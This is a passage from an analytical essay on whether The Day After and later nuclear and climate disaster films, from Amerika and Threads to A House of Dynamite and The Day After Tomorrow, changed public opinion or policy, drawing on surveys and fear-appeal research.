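The treaty is a poor example of the film's influence because Reagan had been asking for something close to it since 1981. Hopkins's draft refers to this "zero option" and to the compromise Reagan offered later, under which each side would have kept an equal but smaller number of missiles. Most of the movement came from the Soviet side. Gorbachev had at first refused to sign any agreement on these missiles unless Reagan also accepted limits on missile defence, but he dropped that condition in February 1987. No one has shown that the film influenced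 his decision. Someone who credits Reagan can still say that a less conciliatory president would not have met Gorbachev in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986, or would have turned down his own proposal when the Soviets accepted it. Several of Reagan's conservative allies did want him to turn it down.

Nicholas Meyer said in 2010 that, contrary to a much-repeated story, the White House never sent him a telegram after one of these meetings to tell him that his film had played a part. He said the line came from a friend's letter.

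### What evidence would settle it

Between 10 October and 7 November 1983 Reagan had seen the film, but Able Archer had not begun and the Pentagon had not yet given him the second briefing, so these four weeks are the closest thing to a test of the film's influence on him. If he had told his staff in that period to soften the "evil empire" language, delay the missiles or prepare a summit, the film would be the obvious explanation, although the bombing of the American barracks in Beirut and the invasion of Grenada happened in the same weeks. There is no sign that he did. Hopkins's draft, from the end of the period, defends existing policy on every point.

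Early drafts of the January speech, and aides' notes to each other about it, would also help. If Reagan or his speechwriters had mentioned the film there as a reason for the new tone, that would be strong evidence, because they had no need to flatter ABC in private. Records of Reagan bringing up the film in arms control meetings would show that it stayed with him, but not that it changed his decisions. His reaction to the 1982 briefing would also be useful evidence. If the briefing left him just as depressed and he carried on as before, we should expect the film to have done no more.

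On present evidence, the film probably made Reagan feel an existing belief more strongly for some days or weeks. It may have slightly influenced the tone of early 1984 by making the briefing more vivid. The record contains no weapons decision that he made differently because of it. His response is a poor guide to how other leaders would respond to a film, since he had spent three decades in Hollywood and was unusually open to stories.

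### Support for the freeze outlasted the movement

The freeze movement declined over the same four years, though it seemed healthy at first. Two weeks after the broadcast, the *New York Times* reported that opponents of the arms race were organising for the 1984 elections. Public support also held up. In the autumn of 1984, Gallup still found roughly three-quarters of Americans in favour of a mutual, verifiable freeze, about the same as in polls before the film.

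Activity fell, and no later demonstration came close to the New York march of June 1982. In March 1986 a group called PRO-Peace set off to walk from Los Angeles to Washington. It had hoped for 5,000 marchers, but about 1,200 started, and within weeks the group ran out of money and folded while the marchers were in the Mojave Desert. Several hundred of them reorganised and reached Washington that November. Walking across a continent is far more demanding than an afternoon in Central Park, so the sizes of the two marches aren't comparable, but the shortfall suggests that the organisers had overestimated how many committed people were left. In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE.

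Some of those who stayed in the movement took greater risks. In February 1987 the police arrested more than 400 protesters, including Carl Sagan, at the Nevada nuclear test site. A survey that asked only whether people supported a freeze would not have shown the movement's loss of followers or the greater risks taken by some who remained.

### Why people stopped campaigning

The freeze resolution that the House passed in May 1983 disappointed the movement because it was not binding. Members could vote for it to show voters that they supported a freeze, then vote for the MX missile a few weeks later. After the Senate set the freeze aside in October, activists could no longer expect Congress to act without a different Senate or president.

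The movement turned next to the 1984 election. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate, supported a freeze, and so did his party's platform. Reagan won 49 of the 50 states, with 59% of the vote to Mondale's 41%.

Combined with the polls, those figures show how little the issue affected the vote. Suppose that 75% of the people who voted supported a freeze. Even if every Mondale voter supported one, at least 75 − 41 = 34% of all voters supported a freeze but did not vote for Mondale, who promised one. Nearly all of them voted for Reagan, so freeze supporters made up at least 34/59, or about 58%, of his voters. If only 70% of voters supported a freeze, the minimum would still be about half. These voters still supported the freeze, but they cared more about something else, such as the recovering economy, or thought that Reagan would negotiate from a stronger position. Politicians could see from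 the result that opposing a freeze would lose them very few votes.

Reagan also offered missile defence to voters who were afraid of nuclear war, and the draft address shows how an aide expected to use it. After the warning about Soviet bad faith, Hopkins had Reagan describe his plan for a technology that would stop missiles before they reached American soil, so that attacks like the one in the film would one day be impossible. The draft admitted that nobody had developed it yet, and many scientists thought nobody could. But missile defence addressed the weakest point in support for a freeze, which was that most supporters did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its word. A shield, if it worked, would not depend on that trust. Missile defence did not reduce support for a freeze in the polls, so it probably converted few people. Its main effect may have been that arms control groups spent much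 of the mid-1980s arguing against it and had less time to argue for their own proposal.

The return of negotiations, a popular explanation for the freeze movement's decline, came too late to explain how the decline began, but it probably explains why the movement did not recover. A campaign to make two governments talk has less to do once they are talking, and the earlier movement lost its audience after the 1963 test ban. Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed in January 1985 to start new talks, which opened that March, and Reagan met Gorbachev in November. Before that, there had been no talks for more than a year after the Soviet walkout. Around the turn of 1984, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved the hands of its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how near the world is to destroying itself, to three minutes to midnight. If a lack of negotiations and a frightening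 film were enough to revive the movement, 1984 should have been its best year.

Lost press attention is harder to assess as a cause of the movement's decline. The great march, the state referendums and the first House votes were new, and reporters tend to cover new things. By June 1984 the *New York Times* was writing about how the film had faded. But a fall in coverage could be a result of the decline as much as a cause, since newspapers have less to report when fewer people march. To separate the two, a researcher would need monthly counts of stories, meetings, donations and members, to see whether coverage or activity fell first.

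Fatigue as an explanation has the same problem. The public's expectation of war had been falling since 1982, and people may have become used to the danger. The steady support for a freeze doesn't rule this out, because people can tire of an issue without changing their opinion on it. Exhaustion among the activists is easier to explain. Many of them had been working since 1980 or 1981 for something that four in five Americans said they wanted, and had seen it stall in Congress and fail to affect an election.

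The timing suggests that political defeat was the main cause of the movement's decline. The movement was losing in Congress before the film and lost its best chance of a sympathetic president a year after it. The other causes either came later or are hard to distinguish from their effects. The movement had plenty of support but no way to get its policy adopted, and the film did not give it one, so it had to ask its volunteers to keep trying things that had not worked.

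### Did the movement partly succeed?

The historian Lawrence Wittner argues that the campaigns against nuclear weapons did restrain Reagan. Wittner says the administration took the freeze seriously as a threat to its weapons programmes in Congress and to the president's re-election, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser from October 1983, told Wittner so. The dates lend this some support. Reagan made the zero option offer in November 1981, a few weeks after huge protests in European cities against the planned missiles. In April 1982, while freeze resolutions were spreading through town meetings, he told protesters he was with them. Talks on long-range missiles began that June, the month of the New York march. The advisers who wanted Reagan to sound less warlike in 1984 were worried about an impression of him that the movement had done much to spread.

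Critics suspected that some of the officials behind the zero option liked it because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. If the critics were right, the protests unintentionally pushed the administration into a popular offer that it might not have made otherwise, and that Reagan could hardly withdraw once Gorbachev accepted it. The European movement deserves more of the credit than the American one.

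Reagan's defenders reply that the missiles produced the treaty. They argue that the Soviet Union had hundreds of intermediate-range missiles and NATO had none, so Moscow had no reason to give up anything until the Pershings arrived, and a freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles where they were. This is a good argument against adopting the freeze that year. It is weaker as an explanation of the 1987 treaty, since deployment at first ended the talks, and the Soviet position softened only under a leader who had his own reasons for wanting to spend less on weapons. The protests and the missiles could both have mattered, because the protests helped to bring about the offer and the missiles gave Moscow a reason to accept it.

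The freeze movement failed by its own standard, because the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing and producing nuclear weapons. The INF Treaty covered missiles that carried only a few per cent of the world's warheads, but it went further than a freeze would have for those missiles, because the two countries destroyed the ones they already had. If the movement helped to bring about the treaty, most of its influence came in 1981 and 1982, before ABC had finished The Day After.

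## Other nuclear-war dramas as tests, 1984 to 2026

The results of *The Day After* may not have been typical, because its audience was exceptionally large and most of it already supported a nuclear freeze. Later dramas differed in these respects, so they give a rough test of whether the 1983 pattern, in which people worried more but kept their opinions on policy, would repeat.

### *Amerika*

ABC's next big drama about the Cold War, *Amerika*, had nearly the opposite message to *The Day After*, suggesting that the danger was weakness rather than weapons. It ran for fourteen and a half hours over seven nights from 15 February 1987. It is set ten years after the Soviet Union has taken over the United States without a war. Nebraskan farmers live in poverty, Soviet-controlled troops under the United Nations flag drive tanks through a refugee camp, and gunmen kill the members of Congress. Kris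 Kristofferson plays a former presidential candidate whose death inspires a revival of patriotism.

Ben Stein, a former speechwriter for President Nixon, proposed such a film in a newspaper column shortly before *The Day After* aired. The idea reached Brandon Stoddard, who had also come up with *The Day After*. ABC never admitted that it wanted to balance one film with the other.

The series set off a long controversy. *The Campaign Against 'Amerika'* (Hackett, 2008) describes it from the protesters' side, as Hackett had advised a student group that took part. The Soviet government threatened to stop cooperating with ABC's Moscow bureau. The threat backfired, because ABC had been considering cancelling the series to save money and now could not do so without appearing to give in. Two neighbours in Madison, Wisconsin, sent thousands of copies of a petition to the chairman of Chrysler, which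 planned to buy 38 of the 204 commercials for about $7 million. Chrysler withdrew about two weeks before the broadcast, saying that its upbeat advertisements did not suit the programme.

The audience for *Amerika* started large and shrank. ABC projected that 70 million people saw at least part of the first night, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The Harvard Crimson reported that 38% of television viewers tuned in on Sunday, 31% on Monday and 26% on Tuesday, before a slight rise to 28% on Wednesday. NZPA-AP's *'Amerika' flops* gives an average rating of 19, against 46 for *The Day After*. About 87.4 million American homes had a television, so a rating of 19 is about 16.6 million homes. Hackett's figure of forty million viewers a night would then mean about 2.4 people in each.

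### What *Amerika* changed

William Adams, whose team had surveyed the public on the night of *The Day After*, questioned a sample before *Amerika* and interviewed viewers again afterwards. The Ethics and Public Policy Center published his figures, taken from a newspaper column by Ben Wattenberg.

| Answer | Before the series | Viewers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending is too high | 45% | 42% |
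| Military spending is too low | 15% | 15% |
| Military spending is about right | 39% | 42% |
| The United Nations is doing a good job | 49% | 50% |
| Americans take their freedoms for granted | 80% | 78% |

These figures help with a question the 1983 surveys left open. Fiske thought *The Day After* had few people left to convert to a freeze. That can't explain the 1987 answers about military spending, because 84% of the sample could still have moved to "too low". Opinion on the United Nations was evenly split, so it had room to fall, but it didn't fall after seven nights of television showing troops under the UN flag terrorising Nebraska.

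But the figures are weaker than they look. The column gives no sample size, and a panel can easily miss a small shift. Suppose that Adams interviewed 300 viewers twice, that 10% of them stopped saying spending was too high, and that 7% started saying so. The standard error of the change is

√((0.10 + 0.07 − 0.03²)/300) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 points, so a fall of three points could easily be chance. He would have needed about 750 viewers for a fall of that size to be twice its standard error.

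The baseline is also a problem, because the first column appears to describe everyone Adams questioned, while the second describes only people who watched. Hackett cites a 1988 study by Kim, Gustainis and Shoar-Ghaffar, which suggested that the protests had given *Amerika* a reputation as an anti-communist morality tale, attracting people who liked that idea and putting off people who did not. If so, the viewers probably favoured military spending more than the full sample did even before the series. If, for example, only 38% of them had thought spending too high beforehand, the later figure of 42% would mean that they had moved four points against its message. To know which way viewers moved, we would need their own earlier answers, which Adams must have had but the column does not give.

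Silvo Lenart and Kathleen McGraw's panel study, published in the *Journal of Politics* in 1989, found that people who watched *Amerika* became more concerned about the Soviet Union, according to *Our House of Cards?*, a conference paper on political fiction by Morris and Evans (2014). This contradicts Wattenberg's conclusion that the series changed almost nobody's mind about anything, but not Adams's numbers, because none of the published questions were about how threatening the Soviet Union was. Together, the two studies look much like the findings on *The Day After*. Viewers worried more about the danger they had seen, but their answers about policy hardly changed.

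Wattenberg thought the lesson for activists was to give people new facts and repeat them. The evidence from 1983 only partly supports him. Viewers of *The Day After* learned new facts but kept their opinions on arms control, so it probably matters which facts people learn.

### Could the effect have come later?

Most surveys of these dramas took place within weeks. Morris and Evans point to research on a "sleeper effect", in which a message persuades people more after time has passed. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues compared the opinions of soldiers who had seen an army film with those of soldiers who had not. The gap was wider after nine weeks than after five days. In a 2007 experiment by Appel and Richter, people who read a story containing false information believed it more two weeks later than immediately after reading. Another team found a similar delayed effect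 with a television drama.

The proposed explanation is that viewers at first discount a claim because it comes from a drama, then remember the claim but forget where they heard it. If *The Day After* had worked like this, a survey taken the same night would have measured the effect when it was smallest.

There are good reasons to doubt a delayed effect. Nelson and Slem found no such shift after ten days, and the extra attention to nuclear war faded with time. The fiction experiments also tested fairly specific claims that readers had little reason to dispute. Viewers in 1983 were unlikely to forget that the pictures of Kansas City came from a film, and politicians were arguing about its meaning before it had finished. A delayed effect is more plausible for beliefs such as how long food supplies would last than for opinions on the freeze.

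### *Threads*

The BBC broadcast *Threads*, written by Barry Hines and directed by Mick Jackson, on 23 September 1984. It follows two Sheffield families through a nuclear attack, and the story continues for thirteen years afterward. Unlike *The Day After*, it includes nuclear winter. Crops fail in the dark, survivors scavenge, and children born after the war barely learn to speak. A narrator and typed captions give casualty estimates, as in a documentary. The film includes no suggestion of what viewers might do to prevent any of this.

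About 7 million people, or one Briton in eight, watched the first broadcast of *Threads*. That was a large audience for BBC Two, but a much smaller share of the population than *The Day After* had reached in the United States. The BBC repeated *Threads* on 1 August 1985, the night after it finally broadcast *The War Game*.

In a sense *Threads* should be a better test of fear than *The Day After*, because it is far bleaker and had no commercials. But the usual evidence for its power is viewers' memories, often of seeing it as children and sleeping badly afterwards. These memories show that the film frightened some people deeply, but not how many, because people it left unmoved have little reason to write about it decades later. They also don't show what viewers came to think about British nuclear weapons.

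Surveys after both the British and the American broadcasts reportedly found that most people wanted an end to the nuclear build-up but feared the Soviet Union too much to put disarmament first. These findings describe opinion after the films, not a change the films caused. They fit the ambivalence about the freeze that earlier American polls had found.

Commentators had warned that *Threads* might turn the public against Margaret Thatcher's government, which was replacing Britain's submarine missiles with the American Trident. The government carried on with Trident and won the 1987 election against a Labour Party that promised to give up British nuclear weapons. But Labour had also lost with a similar promise in 1983, before the film, so we can infer little about the film's effect from the 1987 result.

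### *The Day After* abroad

*The Day After* was also shown abroad. ITV broadcast it in Britain on 10 December 1983, and West German cinemas showed it that winter, as the new American missiles were arriving. The West German parliament had voted on 22 November to accept the missiles, so the film reached German audiences after the decision that their peace movement most wanted to prevent. Cinemagoers had also chosen the subject more deliberately than Americans who left their televisions on, so full cinemas would be weak evidence that the film was changing minds.

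Soviet state television broadcast *The Day After* in 1987. The choice was political, since the same broadcaster attacked *Amerika* that year. The Soviet-affairs analyst Zamascikov (1987), in *‘Amerika’ Shows What TV Is--and Isn’t*, describes a report on the series as the centrepiece of *International Panorama*, a popular weekly programme that gave Soviet viewers a rare look at life in the West. Soviet officials could much more easily accept an American film that showed the horror of nuclear war and did not clearly blame Moscow for starting it.

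Soviet viewers' reactions would be hard to interpret even with a careful survey. A viewer who concluded that both countries should give up missiles was repeating an official slogan, and one who blamed Soviet missiles might not have told an interviewer. Soviet viewers also could not vote on arms policy, so the people whose opinion mattered most were the officials who had already approved the broadcast.

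### Experiments on describing nuclear weapons

More recent studies avoid many of these difficulties by randomly assigning people to read different texts. The studies usually measure support for *using* nuclear weapons, which the 1983 surveys did not.

*Atomic Aversion*, by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, used a survey experiment to test whether Americans regard nuclear attack as unthinkable. It found that their aversion was weak and that they judged the weapons mainly by military usefulness. Similar experiments have followed in China, Britain, France and Israel. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, a majority or near-majority of respondents would support their own government's use of nuclear weapons if it made an attack more effective or saved their soldiers' lives.

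Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells asked whether such answers depend on people having only a vague idea of what the weapons do. The War Prevention Initiative, a peace organisation, has summarised the two experiments they ran in 2018 on a representative sample of Americans. In one, some respondents read vivid details of what nuclear and conventional attacks do to people and buildings. The other varied what respondents learned about the risk that the enemy would retaliate with nuclear weapons.

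Both kinds of information reduced support for a nuclear strike. Readers of the vivid text also felt more sympathy for the civilians under attack and were less likely to hold them responsible for their government's actions. People were more willing to support a strike the president had decided on than to choose one themselves, though vivid detail weakened this deference. The deference resembles the rally that Crossen and colleagues suspected after *The Day After*.

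Why would a description of the horror change opinions here, when two hours of it had not changed opinions on the freeze? The harm of a nuclear war cancelled when Ruth compared a freeze with a build-up, but it does not cancel in a decision to attack. Let *B* be what a strike would gain, *V* the harm to people in the target country as the respondent weighs it, *r* the probability of retaliation and *H* the harm that retaliation would do at home. A strike looks worthwhile if

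*B* > *V* + *r* × *H*

Suppose a respondent puts *B* at 10, *V* at 6, *r* at 0.1 and *H* at 30. The costs come to 9, so he supports the strike. If he then reads about burns and radiation sickness and raises *V* to 8, the costs come to 11 and he opposes it. If he instead leaves *V* at 6 and doubles *r* to 0.2, the costs come to 12 and he also opposes it. The digest reports both routes to opposition, moral concern for the victims and self-interested concern about the danger at home.

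The War Prevention Initiative says that campaigners have avoided graphic descriptions because they believe people need hope, and that the experiments show such descriptions work. The experiments do support using graphic descriptions to make people oppose the use of nuclear weapons. But opposing their use is different from opposing their possession, since supporters of deterrence also want nobody to use the weapons. The Initiative's digest leaves open how the finding could lead to a change in policy.

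It also gives no sample sizes and only the direction of the effects, so a campaigner can't tell from it whether vivid detail changed 2% of answers or 20%. Respondents answered hypothetical questions, presumably soon after reading, and nobody argued the other side afterwards, as George Shultz did after The Day After. The decision would belong to leaders anyway, and some later studies have found large gaps between their views and the public's.

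Russian officials and commentators have talked often about nuclear strikes since 2022, but the Peace Research Center Prague found that public approval of using nuclear weapons against NATO had not changed significantly since before the invasion of Ukraine. Its researchers suggest that the talk made nuclear use seem more normal but also made people more worried about NATO's retaliation. If they are right, *The Day After* could likewise have had two opposing effects that left poll results unchanged in 1983. However, nobody randomly assigned Russians to hear the threats, so other explanations remain.

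### *Oppenheimer*

Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer* (2023), about the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, grossed more than $950 million worldwide and won seven Academy Awards. At an average of $10 a ticket, that is about 95 million tickets. By the higher estimate, *The Day After* reached roughly as many people in the United States in one night.

The film does not show the bombing of Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The audience sees Oppenheimer imagining the effects on the people around him, and some critics objected that the Japanese victims were missing. Judging by Koch and Wells's results, the film leaves out the material most likely to make people oppose the use of nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer does offer a remedy, arguing for international control of atomic energy and against a rush to build the hydrogen bomb, but he loses both arguments, and a viewer could easily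 take the film as history.

The publicity around *Oppenheimer* had less to do with policy than the publicity around *The Day After* in 1983. Much of it concerned the joke of seeing the film on the same day as *Barbie*, and there was no campaign like the nuclear freeze, with a proposal before Congress, ready to use the film. If worry about nuclear war did rise in 2023, a researcher would have to separate the film's effect from that of the war in Ukraine and Russia's threats, which had been in the news for more than a year.

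### *A House of Dynamite*

Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025) is closer to *The Day After* in subject. Somebody launches a single missile towards Chicago, and American officials can't tell who. The film shows the same twenty minutes or so three times, from different parts of the government. Interceptors fail to stop the missile, and the story ends before we learn whether the warhead explodes or how the president responds. Netflix counted about 22 million views in the first three days of streaming. It calculates views by dividing the total hours watched by the film's length, so the figure is not a count of people.

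The Pentagon objected to one detail, an official's statement in the film that the interceptors have a 61% chance of success. In an internal memorandum that October, the Missile Defense Agency said that its interceptors had hit their targets in every test for more than a decade. That was true, but there had been only four such tests. A system that worked 61% of the time would succeed four times in a row about one time in seven (0.61⁴ ≈ 0.14), so four successes were consistent with the film's figure. Over the programme's whole history, interceptors had succeeded in a little over half of their tests, under conditions the testers had planned in advance.

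This dispute was narrower than the one in 1983, but it is more interesting for the study of persuasion. Unlike *The Day After*, *A House of Dynamite* makes a claim about how well a particular policy works. Viewers who believed that claim would have a reason to doubt missile defence, whatever they thought about the horror of nuclear war.

Fiction can change beliefs like that. Morris and Evans describe a 2012 experiment by Mulligan and Habel on *Wag the Dog*, a film in which a president's staff invent a war to distract attention from a scandal. People who watched it were more likely than others to believe that presidents had done this and would do it again. But viewers who believe that interceptors often miss might still disagree about whether to pursue arms talks or a bigger shield, such as the Golden Dome that President Trump had announced that year.

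### Comparing the dramas

| Drama | Audience | Controversy | Implied remedy | Evidence of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* | 80 to 100 million in one night | Freeze groups, conservatives and the White House all campaigned around it | None stated | More concern, hopelessness and intention to act, with steady views on arms policy |
| *Threads* | About 7 million at first | Warnings that it would harm the government | None | Frightened viewers' memories, and opinion after the broadcast |
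| *Amerika* | About 40 million a night | Protests by peace groups, UN supporters and the Soviet government | Patriotism and military strength | More concern about the Soviet Union, with steady views on spending |
| *Oppenheimer* | Perhaps 95 million tickets | Mostly about the missing victims | International control, already a lost cause | Ticket sales, which measure only reach |
| *A House of Dynamite* | About 22 million Netflix views in three days | The Missile Defense Agency disputed the interceptors' failure | Less trust in missile defence | A rebuttal from the agency |

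The most useful comparison is between *The Day After* and *Amerika*. ABC made both, Adams surveyed both audiences, and they leaned in opposite political directions. Neither seems to have changed opinion on policy. *The Day After* might have failed to shift opinion because it didn't take sides, but that explanation doesn't fit *Amerika*, which had a much clearer political message.

The comparison also suggests that the volume of public response to a drama is a poor guide to its effect. ABC received more letters and calls about *Amerika* than about *The Day After*, although *Amerika*'s nightly audience was half the size or less. Much of that response came before the first episode aired.

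## Fear messages and apocalypse fatigue in later research

By the mid-1980s some people in the antinuclear movement doubted that frightening the public did any good. In 1986 Peter Sandman, who studied how people respond to warnings about risk, and JoAnn Valenti advised activists to stop trying to scare people. They had in mind films such as *Threads* and a much-copied speech, known to insiders as the "bombing run", in which the paediatrician Helen Caldicott described what a nuclear warhead would do to the town where she was speaking. Thousands of activists said the speech had brought them into the movement. But Jane Wales, the executive director of Physicians for Social Responsibility, decided its time had passed after a listener interrupted one evening to say that the audience knew all that and to ask what they could do.

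Sandman and Valenti thought that most inactive people had gone numb, in Lifton's sense, to escape their fear, and that more fear would only make them more numb. Vivid details of house fires may persuade people to buy smoke alarms, but they don't help someone who denies that the house they are in is burning. Sandman and Valenti recommended appealing to anger, love and hope, and offering newcomers a first step that was easy, public and likely to achieve something. They thought the freeze campaign had attracted millions of people in 1982 because it offered credible hope.

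They admitted that most experiments suggested the opposite, since scarier messages tended to persuade people more. They replied that researchers had tested calm volunteers on subjects like brushing their teeth, and could not ethically terrify anyone. The objection was fair, but it left their main claim without direct evidence, and they called that claim a wager.

### Threat and efficacy

The listener's question to Caldicott is central to the theories that best fit the 1983 results. In protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 and later revised, a person who hears a warning judges both the threat and the remedy. They consider how bad the harm would be and how likely it is, and also whether the remedy would work, whether they could carry it out, and how burdensome it would be. People are most inclined to protect themselves when the threat seems serious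 and the remedy seems good.

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain how people respond to frightening messages. In her model, people first judge the threat, and if it seems slight they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and ask whether they can do anything about it. People who believe they can act try to reduce the danger, while those who don't try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that somebody is manipulating them.

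| | Believes that action would help | Believes that nothing would help |
|---|---|---|
| Threat seems serious | Acts against the danger | Avoids the subject, denies the danger or rejects the message |
| Threat seems slight | Sees little reason to act | Ignores the message |

*The Day After* left viewers in the top right-hand box. It made nuclear war seem worse and proposed no action, and Schofield and Pavelchak found that people felt less able to prevent a war afterwards. Witte's model therefore explains why no new campaign followed, but it explains the survey's other results less well. The model predicts that such viewers would avoid the subject, yet they thought about it more for several weeks and became more willing to say that they would join a protest. The model also does little to explain why views on arms policy stayed steady, because it concerns whether people will accept a recommended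 action, and the film recommended neither a freeze nor a build-up.

The model is also easy to fit to results after the fact. If people act after a frightening film, a researcher can always infer that they felt capable of acting. A proper test has to vary the threat and the remedy separately, or at least measure how capable people feel before seeing what they do.

### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles covering 248 samples and about 27,000 people. In each experiment, researchers compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The frightening message moved people's answers toward what it recommended by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (*d* = 0.29). If answers follow a bell curve, the typical person who received it was closer to the recommendation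 than 61% of the comparison group, versus 50% if the message had no effect.

| Frightening messages | Average effect (*d*) | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With a statement that the remedy works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Emphasis only on how bad the harm is | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
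| Emphasis only on the audience's own risk | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| Asking for a single action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Asking for repeated actions | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| About the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |

The backfire that some theorists predicted did not appear on average. Frightening messages that offered no remedy still moved people slightly in the intended direction, though only about half as far as messages that included one. Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (*d* = −0.05), but that comparison used only 21 samples and the interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so extra fear could still do modest harm or good.

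Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that researchers had identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. That holds for the categories they compared, but some frightening messages may still backfire, because the results varied far more than chance can explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.29, the reported variation implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, which would put about a quarter of them below zero. Smalec and Klingle's experiment on bulimia, which the meta-analysis includes, shows how this could happen. The frightening message did worse than the comparison when people heard nothing about a remedy (*d* = −0.60) and much better when they did (1.40), though each figure comes from only 22 people.

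*Threatening communication* (2013), a stricter review by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. A greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and greater efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). Because the effect of each depended on the other, these results support Witte's model better than the larger review does. But they come from only six experiments, and a threatening message's failure to change behaviour when efficacy was low is not evidence that it backfired.

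In the larger review, messages that dwelt on how bad the harm would be and neglected the audience's own risk reliably improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour could have been zero (the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.42). This is the most relevant result for *The Day After*. The aftermath of the 1983 broadcast looked similar, with stronger intentions but no surge in action.

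Sandman and Valenti suggested that people respond better to a likely harm than to an enormous one. They thought this might be why warnings about losing a driving licence seemed to work better against drunk driving than warnings about death. In the collection, messages about the audience's own risk had a larger average effect than messages about the size of the harm (0.43 against 0.23), but the intervals overlap, so the difference may be chance.

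Most of this research studied situations quite unlike nuclear politics. Researchers usually tried to change a health habit, and in 194 of the 244 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted by timing, they measured the result on the same day. A vaccination protects the person who gets it, whereas someone who goes to a freeze meeting is no safer unless many others go too. The experiment closest to the nuclear case dates from 1965, when F. A. Powell tried to persuade people to support community fallout shelters. The frightening message worked when it described a threat to the listener's family (*d* = 0.84), made no difference when the threat was to the nation (0.01), and did worse than the comparison when the threat was to the listener (−0.52). Each figure comes from at most 28 people, so these results are only suggestive.

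Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote the 2015 review, advised against relying on fear alone. According to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), she thought teaching people the skills they need to change would work better in most situations. Sandman and Valenti had recommended something similar, although they were wrong if they thought fear usually does harm.

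### Vividness

Vividness and fear are separate qualities of a message. A table of casualty estimates, for example, can be frightening without being vivid. Blondé and Girandola (2016) combined 27 articles with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages, meaning concrete and image-rich ones, had somewhat more effect than plain ones on attitudes (*d* = 0.31) and intentions (*d* = 0.39).

Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), however, noted in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* that vividness had increased persuasion in some experiments, reduced it in others and made no difference in the rest. They argued that the effect depends on whether what a person can recall about the subject favours the message. That would explain why the same pictures of Kansas City burning could confirm opposite views of arms policy. It would also explain Koch and Wells's results, since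 almost anything a reader thinks of while reading about burned civilians counts against a nuclear strike.

### *The Day After Tomorrow*

Climate change offers the closest second test of how a catastrophe film affects its audience, because it is also a vast danger that no individual can prevent. Roland Emmerich's Hollywood disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* opened in May 2004. In it, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current, causing storms around the world and then an ice age. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, arranged national surveys a week before the release, three weeks after it and four months later. He reported the first two in *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). The second survey included extra viewers so that he could compare them with non-viewers.

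According to a later essay on Leiserowitz's research into the film *The Day After Tomorrow*, 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. More than 80% of viewers expected more intense weather over the next fifty years, also compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to believe that warming could cause an ice age, so they had absorbed a part of the plot that scientists consider far-fetched.

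Unlike viewers of *The Day After*, people who saw *The Day After Tomorrow* also supported policies against climate change more than other people did, and more of them said they intended to change their behaviour. These differences remained after Leiserowitz controlled for demographic and political factors. Self-selection could still explain them, as it explained some of the differences in 1983, because those factors would not capture how much people already cared about the climate.

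If the film did cause the difference in policy views, there is a good reason why it might succeed where *The Day After* failed. Its pictures fit only one account of the cause, because nobody thinks that burning more fuel prevents global warming. Suppose that cutting emissions lowers the probability of a catastrophe from *p*₀ to *p*₁ and costs *c*. The cut is worthwhile if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *c*

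A film that raises *H*, the harm, strengthens the case for the cut, whereas in the choice between a freeze and an arms build-up the harm cancelled out, so raising it favored neither.

Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have social impact "at scale". About 10% of Americans saw this one. If it caused the whole 11-point gap in concern, it made some three million more people concerned but raised the national figure by only about one point (0.10 × 11), which is too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect. Leiserowitz accepts that one film may not be enough to change public opinion as a whole.

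With Philip Solomon Hart, he also examined traffic to six websites about global warming and found that it was higher than usual from ten days before the film's release to nineteen days after it. Two research centres launched their pages on the release date and missed the first week of extra traffic. The freeze groups had avoided that mistake in 1983, when the extra attention around The Day After lasted about as long.

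### A gloomy message in 63 countries

People choose which films to watch, but in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) assigned participants to messages at random. Between July 2022 and July 2023 they tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Participants then reported their beliefs, their support for climate policies and their willingness to post a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could work through up to eight pages of numbers, picking out certain combinations, and the researchers paid for a tree for each completed page.

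| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No fall on average |
| Support for climate policies | No fall on average, but lower support among people with low to moderate initial belief |
| Willingness to share the fact | 12.1% higher, the largest rise for any intervention (94% range 9.8 to 14.6) |
| Pages of the tree task | Fewer than in the control group |

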